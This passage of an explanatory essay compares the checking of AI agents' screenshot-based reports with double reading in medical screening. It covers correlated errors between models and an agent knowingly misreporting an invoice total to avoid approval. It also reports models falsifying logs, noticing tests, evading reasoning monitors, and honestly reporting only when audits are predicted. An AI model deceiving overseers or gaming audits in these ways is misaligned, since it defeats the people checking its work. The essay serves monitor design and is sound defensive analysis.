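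Ultrasound offers a clinical parallel, because the person holding the probe decides what to save. British sonographers who scan a fetus at around 20 weeks are required to archive only a small set of still images, and usually nobody reads the scan a second time. In *Video Clip Extraction From Fetal Ultrasound Scans Using Artificial Intelligence*, Day, Venturini and colleagues (2025) tested what a second reader could do with more than stills, using scans of 48 fetuses, half of which had congenital heart disease. Five heart specialists reviewed the stills that sonographers had saved by hand and short video clips that software had cut from the full recording of another scan of the same fetus.

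The original scan had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 92%. When a flag from either the original scan or the second reader counted, sensitivity rose to 89% with stills and 98% with clips, while specificity fell to 83% and 77%. The difference between stills and clips was statistically significant for sensitivity but not for specificity. These figures treat a second reader's "uncertain" as no flag. The specialists found the images insufficient for a decision in about 35% of the reviews with stills and 15% of those with clips. The median review took 1 minute with stills and 3.75 minutes with clips, while the full scans lasted about 20 minutes.

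Like a monitor given a few relevant screenshots from a complete recording, the specialists did well with a selection that the first reader had not made. But the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from who made the selection, because the clips also showed the heart moving, contained far more images, and came from a different scan.

Other clinical studies suggest that stills can sometimes be enough. In *Colposcopy telemedicine*, a pilot study of cervical examinations, scores based on stills chosen by the live examiner identified precancerous changes about as well as live scores did, though both were only moderately accurate. In *Interobserver Agreement in Ultrasound Risk Stratification Systems for Thyroid Nodules*, readers using two of the scoring systems agreed more about small nodules when they saw stills than when they saw video. But readers can agree without being accurate,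 and those who see the same well-chosen image may agree because they all miss whatever lies outside it.

### Privacy and cost

A full recording of somebody's screen can include private messages, medical details and passwords unrelated to the task. Lù and colleagues avoided this by having annotators use accounts created for the project, but a company checking real work can't. It can instead keep recordings only briefly, run the monitor on its own computers, and restrict database access to records relevant to the task. Blacking out parts of a screenshot also protects privacy but may remove evidence the monitor needs. VeriCUA can only read from the machine, through a fixed list of permitted operations, which prevents it from altering data but not from seeing private data.

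Processing more evidence usually takes more computation. The Universal Verifier made 65 model calls to check one typical run with 47 screenshots. In Lù and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 cost about $0.40 per recording when it chose its own screenshots. VeriCUA processed roughly 150,000 to 380,000 tokens (the units in which models process text and images) for each recorded run. When it could inspect a phone directly, it needed only about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds, so checking the stored data can take less computation than searching a recording for signs of it.

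Cui and colleagues limit how much evidence their monitor uses. It first reads the last screenshot and a summary of the actions, opens earlier screenshots if it needs them, and turns to the live machine only if the question is still open. It used an average of 11.9 images per run, compared with 14.1 for the less accurate monitor that received the last 15 screenshots. *Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards*, which describes a different system also called VeriCUA, trains its monitor to make this choice itself. The reward depends on whether the monitor's verdict is correct and how much it uses the live machine.

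## Errors that two readers share

Giving the monitor the scan doesn't help if the monitor misreads it the same way the agent did. If each misreads a share *q* of images and their errors have correlation *r*, the monitor is wrong with probability *q* + *r*(1 − *q*) when the agent is wrong. For example, if both misread 20% of images, the monitor fails on 20% of the agent's errors when their errors are independent, and on 74% when the correlation is 0.67.

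### The effective number of readers

A developer might hope to solve this by polling several models. The *effective number of readers* is the number of independent readers whose average vote would be as steady as the vote of the actual group. If each vote has variance *σ*², the average of *n* independent votes has variance *σ*²/*n*. If every pair of votes has correlation *r*, the variance is *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Setting this equal to *σ*²/*n*ₑ, where *n*ₑ is the effective number, gives

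*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For five models with a correlation of *r* = 0.67, the effective number of readers is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.67) = 5 / 3.68, or about 1.4. Adding more models of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 1.5 here.

In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 vision-language models on three sets of questions about images. The models belong to eight families, such as Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo, whose members share an architecture and much of their training. On VQAv2, a set of 20,001 questions about photographs, the average correlation was 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families.

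Bugaud estimates that the 17 models amount to 2.86 effective voters on VQAv2, and between 2.5 and 3.6 across the three benchmarks, so most of their votes are redundant. Bugaud's formula uses squared correlations, which raises the estimate. The formula above gives about 1.7 with the average correlation between all pairs.

Using models from different families helps only a little. Five models from five different families would have an effective number of 1.6 instead of 1.4. In the earlier example with 20% error rates, a monitor from another family would still fail on 62% of the agent's errors. Most of the correlation seems to come from questions that are hard for every model.

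### Voting by family

Weighting each model's vote by its accuracy gave 86.7% on VQAv2, only 0.4 percentage points better than the best single model. Choosing the best of the models' answers to each question would have scored 95.1%.

Bugaud calls a question *misleading* if the best model gets it right and the majority vote gets it wrong. These questions make up 2.5% of VQAv2. The best model scored 79% on them, rather than 100%, because the benchmark gives partial credit when human annotators disagree. The vote scored zero by definition, so the size of the group is more informative than the score. On another 7.1% of questions, the best model was wrong but some other model was right, and the vote scored 31%. Compared with the best model alone, voting therefore gained about 2.2 points on the second group and lost about 2.0 on the misleading questions.

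Five of the 17 models are from the Qwen2.5-VL family, so their shared mistakes can outvote better answers. To counter this, Bugaud combines each family's answers into one and then holds a vote between families, weighted by accuracy.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Weighted vote of 17 models | Vote by family |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (photographs) | 86.3% | 86.7% | 86.6% |
| TextVQA (text in images) | 82.9% | 85.9% | 85.3% |
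| GQA (objects and their relations) | 64.3% | 64.0% | 64.2% |

Family voting raised the score on VQAv2's misleading questions from zero to 26%. But it lost 1.5 points on the much larger group of questions that both the best model and the majority had answered correctly, which cancelled the gain. Family voting did the most harm on TextVQA, the benchmark closest to reading invoices. Bugaud attributes this to giving weak models more influence at the expense of the Qwen2.5-VL family, which is good at reading text. Two of the other models scored below 50% on that benchmark.

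A milder correction reduces the weight of each model in a large family but doesn't limit the family to one vote. Combined with extra weight for families that contain a strong model, it beat the ordinary weighted vote on all three benchmarks, but by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. A classifier trained to choose between the candidate answers gained 2.5 points on GQA and less than one point on the other two. All of these methods need questions with known answers to set the weights.

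### When readers choose the same wrong answer

Two readers can both be wrong and still disagree. If the agent wrongly enters the total as 1,240.00 and the monitor misreads it as 1,438.00, comparing the figures exposes a problem. The dangerous case is when both give the same wrong answer. Correlations based only on whether each reader was right or wrong don't measure how often that happens.

Evidence from text suggests that shared errors are common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Wrong answers are more likely to match when there are few options. An invoice total could be any number, but a model that misreads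 it will often pick another amount on the page, so there may be few plausible wrong answers there too.

Models from different companies can also share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. For a vision-language model from Meta and a text-only model from the same series, the figure was 97%. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for shared characteristics such as the developer. Replacing both the agent and the monitor with more accurate models may therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones harder to catch.

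Two readers can make the same mistake even when both are highly confident. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were confidently wrong in the same way on some difficult science questions. The comparison used only 46 questions, too few to give a good estimate of how common such errors are.

### Answers that ignore the image

One possible cause of shared errors is that both models answer from expectation instead of from what the image shows. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) measures this by blurring the part of the image that a question is about. For the question "Is there a spoon in the image?", software finds the region that best matches "spoon" and blurs it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence then measures how much the blur changes the model's probabilities for its next word. A score near zero means the blur made almost no difference to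 the answer.

Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of the answers were insensitive by this measure. Such answers can still depend on the image. In a test of one model on 200 questions, blurring the relevant region left 42% of answers nearly unchanged, but blurring the whole image left only 6% unchanged.

Zhang argues that the models' vision components detect the blur but that this information does not reach the answer. A simple classifier given the output of each model's vision component could tell blurred images from clear ones with 72–79% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The models' most probable next word changed in only 2–11% of the same cases. This is suggestive, but a blur can be detectable without removing the information needed to answer. A blurred spoon may still be recognisable, in which case the answer should stay the same.

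The models tended to be insensitive on the same questions. The average rank correlation between their sensitivity scores was 0.51 within families and 0.37 across families, so pairing models from different families again gave a modest improvement.

Zhang also looked for questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B were all insensitive, confident and wrong, and found 11. In the six published examples, each model was over 99% confident, and the errors included denying that a clearly visible object was there. Zhang calls the three models independently trained, but two are from Qwen. Some of the questions also have yes-or-no answers, so models that get them wrong necessarily agree. The examples show that high confidence from all three models does not guarantee a correct answer, but 11 cases are too few to estimate how often they are all confidently wrong.

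The blur test could still be an additional check on a monitor. If the monitor gives the invoice total as 1,240.00, and blurring the line labelled "Total" makes no difference, the monitor probably read another line. But insensitivity to blurring doesn't predict errors consistently. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered questions about whether objects were present, 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of its answers were wrong, and none of the most sensitive fifth were. On a benchmark of visual details, the pattern reversed, with error rates of 15% for the least sensitive fifth and 25% for the most sensitive. The model's ordinary confidence was the best signal, single or combined, in 10 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark.

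### A committee that improved on its members

Combining models can work even when their errors are correlated. In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026) built a committee of five judges from four model lines to find *hallucinations*, statements in a model's answer that the image does not support. Each judge received the image, the question and the answer, and marked unsupported words. Four of the judges were trained further for the task, each on a different sample of examples to make their errors less alike. The committee's final marking included every character that at least two judges had marked.

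The table shows how closely the marks matched those of human annotators. The score is the number of characters marked by both, divided by the number marked by either.

| Language | Best single judge | At least one vote | At least two votes | At least four votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.373 | 0.358 | 0.393 | 0.359 |
| French | 0.412 | 0.423 | 0.432 | 0.366 |
| Italian | 0.442 | 0.423 | 0.476 | 0.408 |
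| Chinese | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.494 | 0.450 |

The two-vote rule beat every individual judge in all four languages. It is a compromise between the "either" and "both" rules because it removes false alarms that only one judge raises, without requiring all the judges to spot the same error. The committee also ranked first in three of the four languages on a separate set of examples.

Characters marked by more judges were more likely to be errors. When all five judges marked a character, an average of 2.1 of the three human annotators had marked it too, compared with 0.5 when only one judge did. But about 45% of the annotators' marks were on characters that no judge had marked. Not all of these are clear misses, because the annotators often disagreed, but they show that the judges can all miss many of the same errors.

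Ehsan and colleagues also tried adding classifiers that read the internal activations of Qwen3-VL models. These classifiers did about as well as individual judges at marking the right characters, but adding them did not improve overall performance because their errors were highly correlated with the committee's. A reader that relies on a similar model is not independent just because it uses a new method.

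### Cancers that both readers miss

Like the English radiologists described earlier, radiologists in Norway often miss the same cancers. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 Norwegian women whose mammograms two radiologists scored independently. For 23% of the 3,024 cancers found at screening, only one radiologist had flagged the mammogram. Both had passed the mammogram for 735 of the 911 interval cancers, which appeared within two years of screening. These counts imply that when one radiologist missed a cancer, the other also missed it about 64% of the time. With the same miss rate, the figure would be 29% if the two radiologists' misses were unrelated.

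As in the English data, the 64% overstates shared human error because some of the tumours were not visible. When radiologists reviewed the earlier images of 46 interval cancers for *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, they classified 17% as missed and 41% as showing no sign of cancer, with the rest in between. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which 20–25% of interval cancers were visible. If only a quarter of the Norwegian interval cancers were visible, the second radiologist would have shared about a third of the first one's misses, compared with 17% if their errors were independent.

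Disagreement also depends on what counts as a flag. *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) reports that readers in London disagreed on only 8.5% of the cancers found at screening. Norwegian radiologists flag even findings they consider probably benign, which may explain part of the difference.

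### Whether people and AI miss different things

The most direct comparison comes from head scans of 3,902 patients in Stockholm, 176 of whom had bleeding in or around the brain. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) compared two radiologists and three AI products on these scans. The first radiologist missed 24 bleeds. The second radiologist missed 8 of those 24, and the best AI, made by Aidoc, missed 7.

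The table adds two mammography studies. The last column is the correlation between the two readers' misses, calculated from the published results.

| First reader and second reader | First reader's misses that the second shared | Second reader's miss rate on all cases | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, Norwegian mammograms | about 64% | 29% | about 0.5 |
| Two radiologists, head scans | 33% | 5% | 0.55 |
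| Radiologist and Aidoc, head scans | 29% | 10% | 0.26 |
| Radiologist and best AI, Swedish mammograms | 50% | 18% | 0.45 |
| Radiologist and AI, mammograms of breast cancer survivors | 69% | 40% | 0.54 |

On the head scans, the second radiologist missed only bleeds that the first had also missed, while the AI's misses overlapped less with the first radiologist's. But the second radiologist worked later and probably had the first report, which could explain the full overlap, since a bleed that the first had found would be hard to overlook. Any bleed that all five readers missed is absent from the data, because nobody re-examined the scans they all called normal.

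The choice of AI also mattered. Another product in the same study found 64% of all bleeds but only 3 of the 24 that the first radiologist had missed. A weak second reader may mostly catch the obvious cases that the first reader has already caught.

The Swedish mammograms come from *External Evaluation of 3 Commercial Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Independent Assessment* (Salim, Wåhlin and colleagues, 2020). Counting a flag from either one, the first radiologist and the best AI caught 88.6% of cancers, more than the two radiologists caught together. If the AI's misses had been independent of the first radiologist's, the pair would have caught about 96%. The last row comes from *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, where other methods such as ultrasound found many of the cancers, and some may not have been visible on the mammogram.

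Larger screening datasets also show that AI and radiologists have difficulty with some of the same cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, a system set to flag 10% of examinations flagged 92.8% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but only 38.2% of interval cancers. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's system detected 25.0% of interval cancers. An AI may also flag an examination without locating the tumour. Among the 46 interval cancers described above, an AI marked the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11.

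AI and human readers tend to miss different things. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which AI and people disagreed. The median size was 9 mm for cancers the AI missed and 21 mm for those people missed. These cancers were selected for disagreement, so they don't show how often both readers miss the same one.

The evidence that AI and radiologists raise different false alarms is clearer. According to AuntMinnie's *False-positive DBT findings differ between AI, radiologists*, only 13% of 541 false alarms came from both the AI and the radiologist. The published rates imply a correlation of about 0.15, compared with about 0.5 for the pairs of English radiologists described earlier. Requiring both readers to flag a case would therefore remove more false alarms with a human–AI pair than with two radiologists, while accepting a flag from either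 reader would add more.

Outside medicine, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had people and image classifiers label 4,800 photographs with added noise. They estimated the correlation between readers' underlying confidence at about 0.4 for a person and a machine, 0.7 for two people, and 0.65–0.75 for two machines. Human–machine pairs were generally more accurate than two people or two machines, but a person paired with a weak classifier did not always beat two people. The classifiers predate today's vision-language models, which learn from human writing as well as images and may make more human-like mistakes.

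### Ways to make readers more independent

The most direct evidence is for using another model family, which reduced correlation from 0.67 to 0.53 on VQAv2. This reduction is useful if the alternative model is about as accurate. The TextVQA results are a reason not to choose a much weaker model just because it is different.

Adding a person is likely to help more than adding another machine. The photograph and head-scan studies both found that errors overlapped less between a person and a machine than between two people, and the photograph study also found less overlap than between two machines. Neither study tested people checking an agent's screenshots, where boredom or unfamiliar software could cause other errors.

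New visual information can help more than another reader. In *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*, two radiologists read standard mammograms of 24,301 women in Oslo, while two others read tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image from X-rays taken at several angles. The standard readers found 146 and 152 cancers individually and 175 together. Each tomosynthesis reader alone found more than 175, and together they found 227, including 55 that both standard readers had missed.

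Enlarging or cropping a screenshot adds information only if the first reader received a reduced copy. It could help a model read a small or blurred figure, but it would not stop the model from confusing two legible amounts. Lù and colleagues' comparison did not isolate the effect of resolution. Zhang's blur test gives some reason to doubt that enlarging or cropping would help, since changing the relevant region often left the answer the same.

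A check that doesn't use the image can fail for entirely different reasons than a reader that does. Wei and colleagues found bugs by comparing programs with a model's judgements, which is good evidence of this. However, such checks only help with facts that the machine stores or that follow from arithmetic.

Asking the monitor a different question could plausibly reduce shared errors, but these studies did not measure the effect. For example, the monitor could list every labelled amount, as suggested earlier for the agent, instead of naming only the total. But it would still be the same model reading the same pixels, and if it misreads the label "Subtotal", it will make the same mistake with either question.

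## When the agent's report is deceptive

Most of the errors so far have been honest mistakes in which the agent, and sometimes the monitor too, misread the scan. An agent can also report a figure it never read, or one that contradicts what it read.

### Three routes to the same wrong figure

Suppose the agent reports an invoice total of 1,240.00 when the supplier charged 1,488.00. It could have got there in three ways:

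- *Perceptual error.* The agent took the subtotal for the total, as in the original example.
- *Unsupported description.* The scan never loaded, and the agent made up a plausible figure and a page layout to go with it, like the mirages that Asadi and colleagues collected.
- *Known falsehood.* The agent read 1,488.00 correctly, but payments above 1,250.00 need a manager's approval, so it entered and reported a figure that would go straight through.

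The report can be worded identically in all three cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence. The upload log shows whether the agent received the scan. The developer can also rerun the agent on a copy of the scan with every amount changed. An agent that confuses two lines will report the new subtotal, which an agent that ignores the image could not obtain. If the agent reports 1,488.00 when rerun without the approval limit, the limit may have been the motive for the earlier figure. The most direct evidence that the report was knowingly false would be the correct total in the agent's trace or in a note it saved. Models' answers vary between runs, so the developer needs to repeat each rerun several times.

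The monitor can reject the report without establishing whether the agent intended to deceive. If the scan shows 1,488.00, the report is wrong whatever the cause. If there is no scan, the monitor can reject the figure as unsupported without showing that it is false, which is how VeriCUA rejected most false reports of completion. A monitor that had to establish intent first would let many wrong payments through.

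The right response to a false report depends on its cause. The remedy for a misreading is a sharper scan or a different model, and the remedy for a missing scan is to repair the upload. If the agent knew the report was false, that is a reason to recheck its earlier reports, including those the monitor accepted.

### Tests with the image removed

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, defines deception as a response to the user that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. In one test, OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, and measured how often models responded deceptively. The older model o3 did so 87% of the time and GPT-5 9% of the time.

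OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on similar cases by removing important content from users' requests, such as an image the user was asking about, and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not do the task. The low rate therefore shows that the model learned to admit this, but it is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in situations unlike those in training.

The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later with GPT-5.2, reports the missing-chart test both for prompts with strict output requirements, such as giving only an integer, and for lenient prompts.

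| Model | Original test | Lenient format | Strict format |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 9% | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 34.1% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 54% | 88.8% |

The first column may not be comparable with the others, because the prompts may have changed between the two cards. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 took the same test, though, and the newer model did worse in both formats. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to GPT-5.2 putting strict instructions ahead of declining to answer. That can't explain all of it, since the rate also rose by 20 percentage points under the lenient format.

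Over the same period, the deception rate in ordinary use fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, according to monitors that read the models' reasoning. Requests with missing images are probably a small part of ordinary use, so the overall rate can improve while this failure gets worse. A company whose agent reads scans all day needs the deception rate for requests with missing images.

Anthropic runs a broader test that covers missing inputs of any kind. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model an honesty rate of 93.8% on prompts that refer to missing context. The deception tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used coding tasks and an unavailable search tool. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra. This is encouraging for missing images too, but honesty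 about one kind of missing input may not carry over to another. GPT-5.2 acknowledged broken browsing tools about as often as GPT-5.1 did, but it did much worse on missing charts.

None of these rates separates unsupported descriptions from known falsehoods. A model that answers a question about an absent chart may have detected that the chart was missing and answered anyway, or it may have processed the question as if the chart were there. OpenAI's test counts both cases as deception.

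### Incentives to misreport

The strict-format result shows that an incentive can change what a model reports about an image. The chart was missing in both conditions, and demanding a bare integer raised GPT-5.2's failure rate by 35 points. Rerunning the agent without the approval limit could therefore change an answer that was never based on the image. A different total does not by itself prove that the agent knew the right one, though a change to the correct total is better evidence that it did.

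Goals have a similar effect in tests without images. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* includes a test of whether the model falsifies logs. GPT-5 falsified them in 3.4% of runs when the instructions stated a goal weakly, and in 21% when they stated it strongly, for example by adding that nothing else mattered. A developer who tells an invoice agent to clear the queue no matter what may make its reports less reliable.

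The MASK benchmark measures whether pressure can make a model assert something it believes to be false. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reproduces figures showing that Claude Mythos Preview stayed honest 95.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 89.1%. One could adapt the test to invoices by asking the model for the total without pressure, then asking again under instructions that favour a lower figure. Counting only the invoices the model read correctly the first time would exclude most perceptual errors and leave the reports it had reason to know were false.

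### Looking for ungrounded answers in the activations

A model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input, might show whether it used the image even if its output does not. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the model's behaviour from these activations.

Ben-Levi and colleagues trained probes on the paired responses described earlier, in which one wording of a question produced a mirage and another did not. They labelled a response as a mirage if the model gave the same answer in very similar words without the image, and as grounded if the model said it couldn't answer without the image.

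The table gives accuracy on three benchmarks for two open-weight models, where guessing would score 50%. The first column of results is for a classifier that reads only the words of the response. The second is for a linear probe on the activations from the run with the image. The third is for a probe on the difference between the activations with and without the image.

| Model and benchmark | Words only | Activations | Difference in activations |
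|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, radiology | 62% | 75% | 97% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, college subjects | 58% | 65% | 91% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, medical exams | 67% | 68% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B, radiology | 59% | 72% | 96% |
| Qwen3-32B, college subjects | 55% | 58% | 79% |
| Qwen3-32B, medical exams | 45% | 57% | 76% |

The result in the third column is less impressive than it looks, because some of the probe's accuracy may come from how the researchers made the labels. They defined a mirage by comparing runs with and without the image, and this probe receives activations from both. A developer who can do the second run could also just compare the two answers, without any access to activations.

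The single-run probe would be more useful to a monitor, but it is weak. If one answer in a hundred is ungrounded, a probe that catches 72% of ungrounded answers and wrongly flags 28% of grounded ones would flag nearly 40 grounded answers for each ungrounded one it caught. It could still help rank answers for closer checking. Probes on individual attention heads, small components within each layer, reached 81% for Qwen on radiology, but the researchers reported the best result among all the heads on the test data, which tends to inflate the figure.

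Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes: the model may guess from the text and ignore the image, or it may form a representation of visual content that isn't there and answer from that. The probes worked best on the radiology questions, where 98% of the mirages came from questions a person would need the image to answer, compared with 58% for the college subjects and 50% for the medical exams. They present this explanation as a hypothesis, since they did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed. Their labels are also only a proxy, because a model can use an image and still give the answer it would have guessed.

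A probe for grounding tests whether an agent used the image, not whether its report is honest. An agent that read 1,488.00 and reported 1,240.00 did use the image. If the second cause is real, an agent can also describe a scan it never received with no sign in its activations that the description is invented.

### Whether a model can tell what it saw

One way to check a suspicious report is to ask the agent whether it really saw the figure. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can answer that kind of question. They changed a model's activations to introduce a concept such as "dog", so they knew the concept had not come from the image.

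To find the direction that represents a concept, the experimenters recorded the model's activations for a request to talk about that concept and subtracted the average for unrelated words. They added this direction while the model wrote its answer. The model had to name the main object in the image, say whether an experimenter had injected a thought, and name the thought. A trial counted as a clean identification if the model reported the injection, named the right concept and did not also list that concept as something it saw.

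With a plain grey image, Gemma-3-27B cleanly identified the injected concept in 34.7% of 150 trials. It reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one. When the prompt asked for the first word that came to mind, the same injection made it name the concept 3.3% of the time, so asking about injected thoughts brought out information that ordinary steering did not. None of the other five models named concepts reliably. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, detected 61% of the injections but named the exact concept in about 3% of trials.

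Gemma's success depended on the image being empty. When the image contained an unrelated object, clean identifications fell to 2.7%. When the prompt lacked a sentence explaining that injected thoughts are separate from the image, Gemma reported the concept as something it saw in 65% of trials, compared with 23% with it. With another prompt wording, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of the images when the researchers had injected nothing.

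The researchers also injected concepts at the positions where the model processes the image, using directions derived from pictures. At the most effective setting, Gemma reported seeing the absent object in 62% of trials and never reported an injection. In a test with 108 real photographs, this kind of injection put the absent object into 87% of captions, compared with none without an injection. When asked directly whether the object was in the photograph, the model said yes only 12–19% of the time, compared with 7% without an injection.

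So a model's statement that it saw something is poor evidence that it did, and a false statement need not be a lie. The gap between captions and direct questions also suggests that a developer can ask for the same fact both ways and look at the image if the answers conflict. However, the injections were artificial, and most of the detailed experiments used one model and simple objects. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues do not claim that ordinary hallucinations arise in the same way.

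### Where the clinical model breaks

A deceptive agent's false reports could be selected for getting past the monitor, either because the agent anticipates what the monitor will miss or because training rewarded the reports that passed. A radiologist's mistakes are not selected this way, though both readers may err on the same hard images. A monitor that catches 80% of honest mistakes may therefore catch a much smaller share of deliberate falsehoods, and we cannot estimate that share from studies of honest readers.

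The agent also has more control over the evidence. A sonographer chooses which stills to save but has no reason to hide a defect. A deceptive agent can avoid opening a page that would contradict its report. This is another reason to give the monitor evidence that the agent did not choose, such as the supplier's original email.

The first reader may also behave differently when it expects no check. Coolen and colleagues acknowledged that this could happen with radiologists, and a deceptive agent might be honest only when it expects a check. Apollo Research found that in 48% of samples, GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded, so models do sometimes consider whether someone is checking.

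Making tests resemble ordinary work reduces this problem. For its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took real conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had the new model write a new final reply, and automatically labelled the results for deception and other problems. But it is hard to reconstruct ordinary work perfectly. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks in a simulation, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 8.83% of runs, compared with 0.75% in the original work. Several models had done the original work, so some of the gap may reflect differences between models. When GPT-5.6 Sol was run on the same simulated tasks, the rate was 2.56%.

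Voiced suspicion does not always change the result. The smaller GPT-6 Sol received 36% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and about 37% fewer on tasks where no model had voiced suspicion. This comparison would miss any suspicion that a model leaves out of its reasoning trace. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when researchers instructed it to, particularly monitors that read only its reasoning.

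### How often random audits catch a repeated falsehood

An audit of real work avoids the problem of reconstruction, and a developer who can't afford to check everything can audit a random sample. Let *q* be the probability that the developer audits any given output, and *d* the probability that an audit exposes a false report. Each false report is then exposed with probability *qd* and gets through with probability 1 − *qd*. If the outcomes are independent, all of *n* false reports get through with probability (1 − *qd*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

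1 − (1 − *qd*)ⁿ.

With *q* = 0.1, *d* = 0.8 and *n* = 50, this is 1 − 0.92⁵⁰, or about 98%. Checking one output in ten is therefore nearly certain to expose an agent that repeats a falsehood fifty times, but a single falsehood has a 92% chance of getting through. On average, 11.5 false reports would get through before the first exposure. If each one underpaid a supplier by 248.00, the total would be about 2,850.

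The 98% figure depends on the agent being unable to predict the audits and on the monitor being equally likely to catch every falsehood. A deceptive agent would undermine both assumptions.

| Situation | Chance of catching at least one of 50 |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable audits, each 80% likely to expose a falsehood | 98% |
| Agent predicts nine audits in ten | 36% |
| Agent predicts every audit | 0% |
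| Monitor always catches four kinds of falsehood in five and never the fifth, kind chosen at random | 80% |
| Monitor always misses the agent's kind of falsehood | 0% |

In the second row, the agent reports honestly whenever it predicts an audit. Out of every 100 opportunities to lie, it predicts an audit in 9 and reports honestly. It lies in the other 91, and the developer audits only 1 of those. The developer still audits a tenth of all outputs, but only 1/91, or 1.1%, of the false reports.

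The fourth row has the same average detection rate as the first, 80%, but repeated attempts no longer make detection much more likely. If the agent keeps telling the kind of falsehood that the monitor misses, fifty attempts are no more likely to expose it than one. Auditing every output would not raise the detection rate above 80%. If training has favoured falsehoods that get past the monitor, most of the agent's false reports will be of the kind that the monitor misses, and the true detection rate will be closer to zero.

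The company can prevent the agent from predicting audits by choosing which outputs to audit only after the agent has submitted its report, using a random draw that the agent cannot see or influence. The software has to preserve the scan and the other evidence for every output, since a recording that starts only when an audit is due would reveal the audit to the agent. An audit chosen this late can't stop the payment it examines unless the company holds payments until after the draw.

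If a monitor always misses a certain kind of falsehood, more audits by that monitor won't catch it. A different check might, so some of the audits should go to a person with the original invoice or to a program that compares the invoice with the supplier's records.

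## Who settles a disagreement, and on what evidence

When a second reading contradicts the first, someone has to decide which one to act on. Breast screening programmes have used several methods to do this for decades, with little evidence for choosing among them.

### Third readers and panels

Cooper and colleagues report that 13 English centres in the CO-OPS trial gave disagreements to a third reader and 33 gave them to a panel of two or more. Some programmes send only disagreements for this further review, while others send every recall, so that a panel can overrule two readers who agree.

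Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2017), in *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus*, describe how Norway reviewed every recall between 1996 and 2005. Each reader scored a mammogram from 1 (normal) to 5 (malignant), and any score of 2 or more led to a consensus meeting. The meetings dismissed 67% of the cases flagged by only one reader and 18% of those flagged by both. They could not dismiss a finding scored 3 or higher unless the reader who gave that score agreed.

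In an older Dutch arrangement, the readers first discussed their disagreements, which settled 45% of them. A panel decided the rest and recalled the woman if any one member wanted to. Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues (2004), in *Independent Double Reading of Screening*, estimate that recalling all 183 women whose cases reached the panel would have raised the number of cancers found at repeat screens from 4.4 to 4.5 per 1,000. So the panel dismissed some cancers even under this rule.

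Hackney and colleagues found 26 relevant papers, but none compared a third reader with a panel on the same disagreements. Some British centres prefer panels because they expect a group to miss fewer cancers, but the review found no evidence for this. Indirect comparisons conflict. In a Dutch experiment with test cases, consensus led to more recalls than arbitration (74% against 53%), while a British study from 1998 found fewer recalls and fewer small invasive cancers with consensus.

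A known weakness of panels is that a dominant member can sway the others. One Finnish team avoided discussion for this reason and took a majority vote of independent readings.

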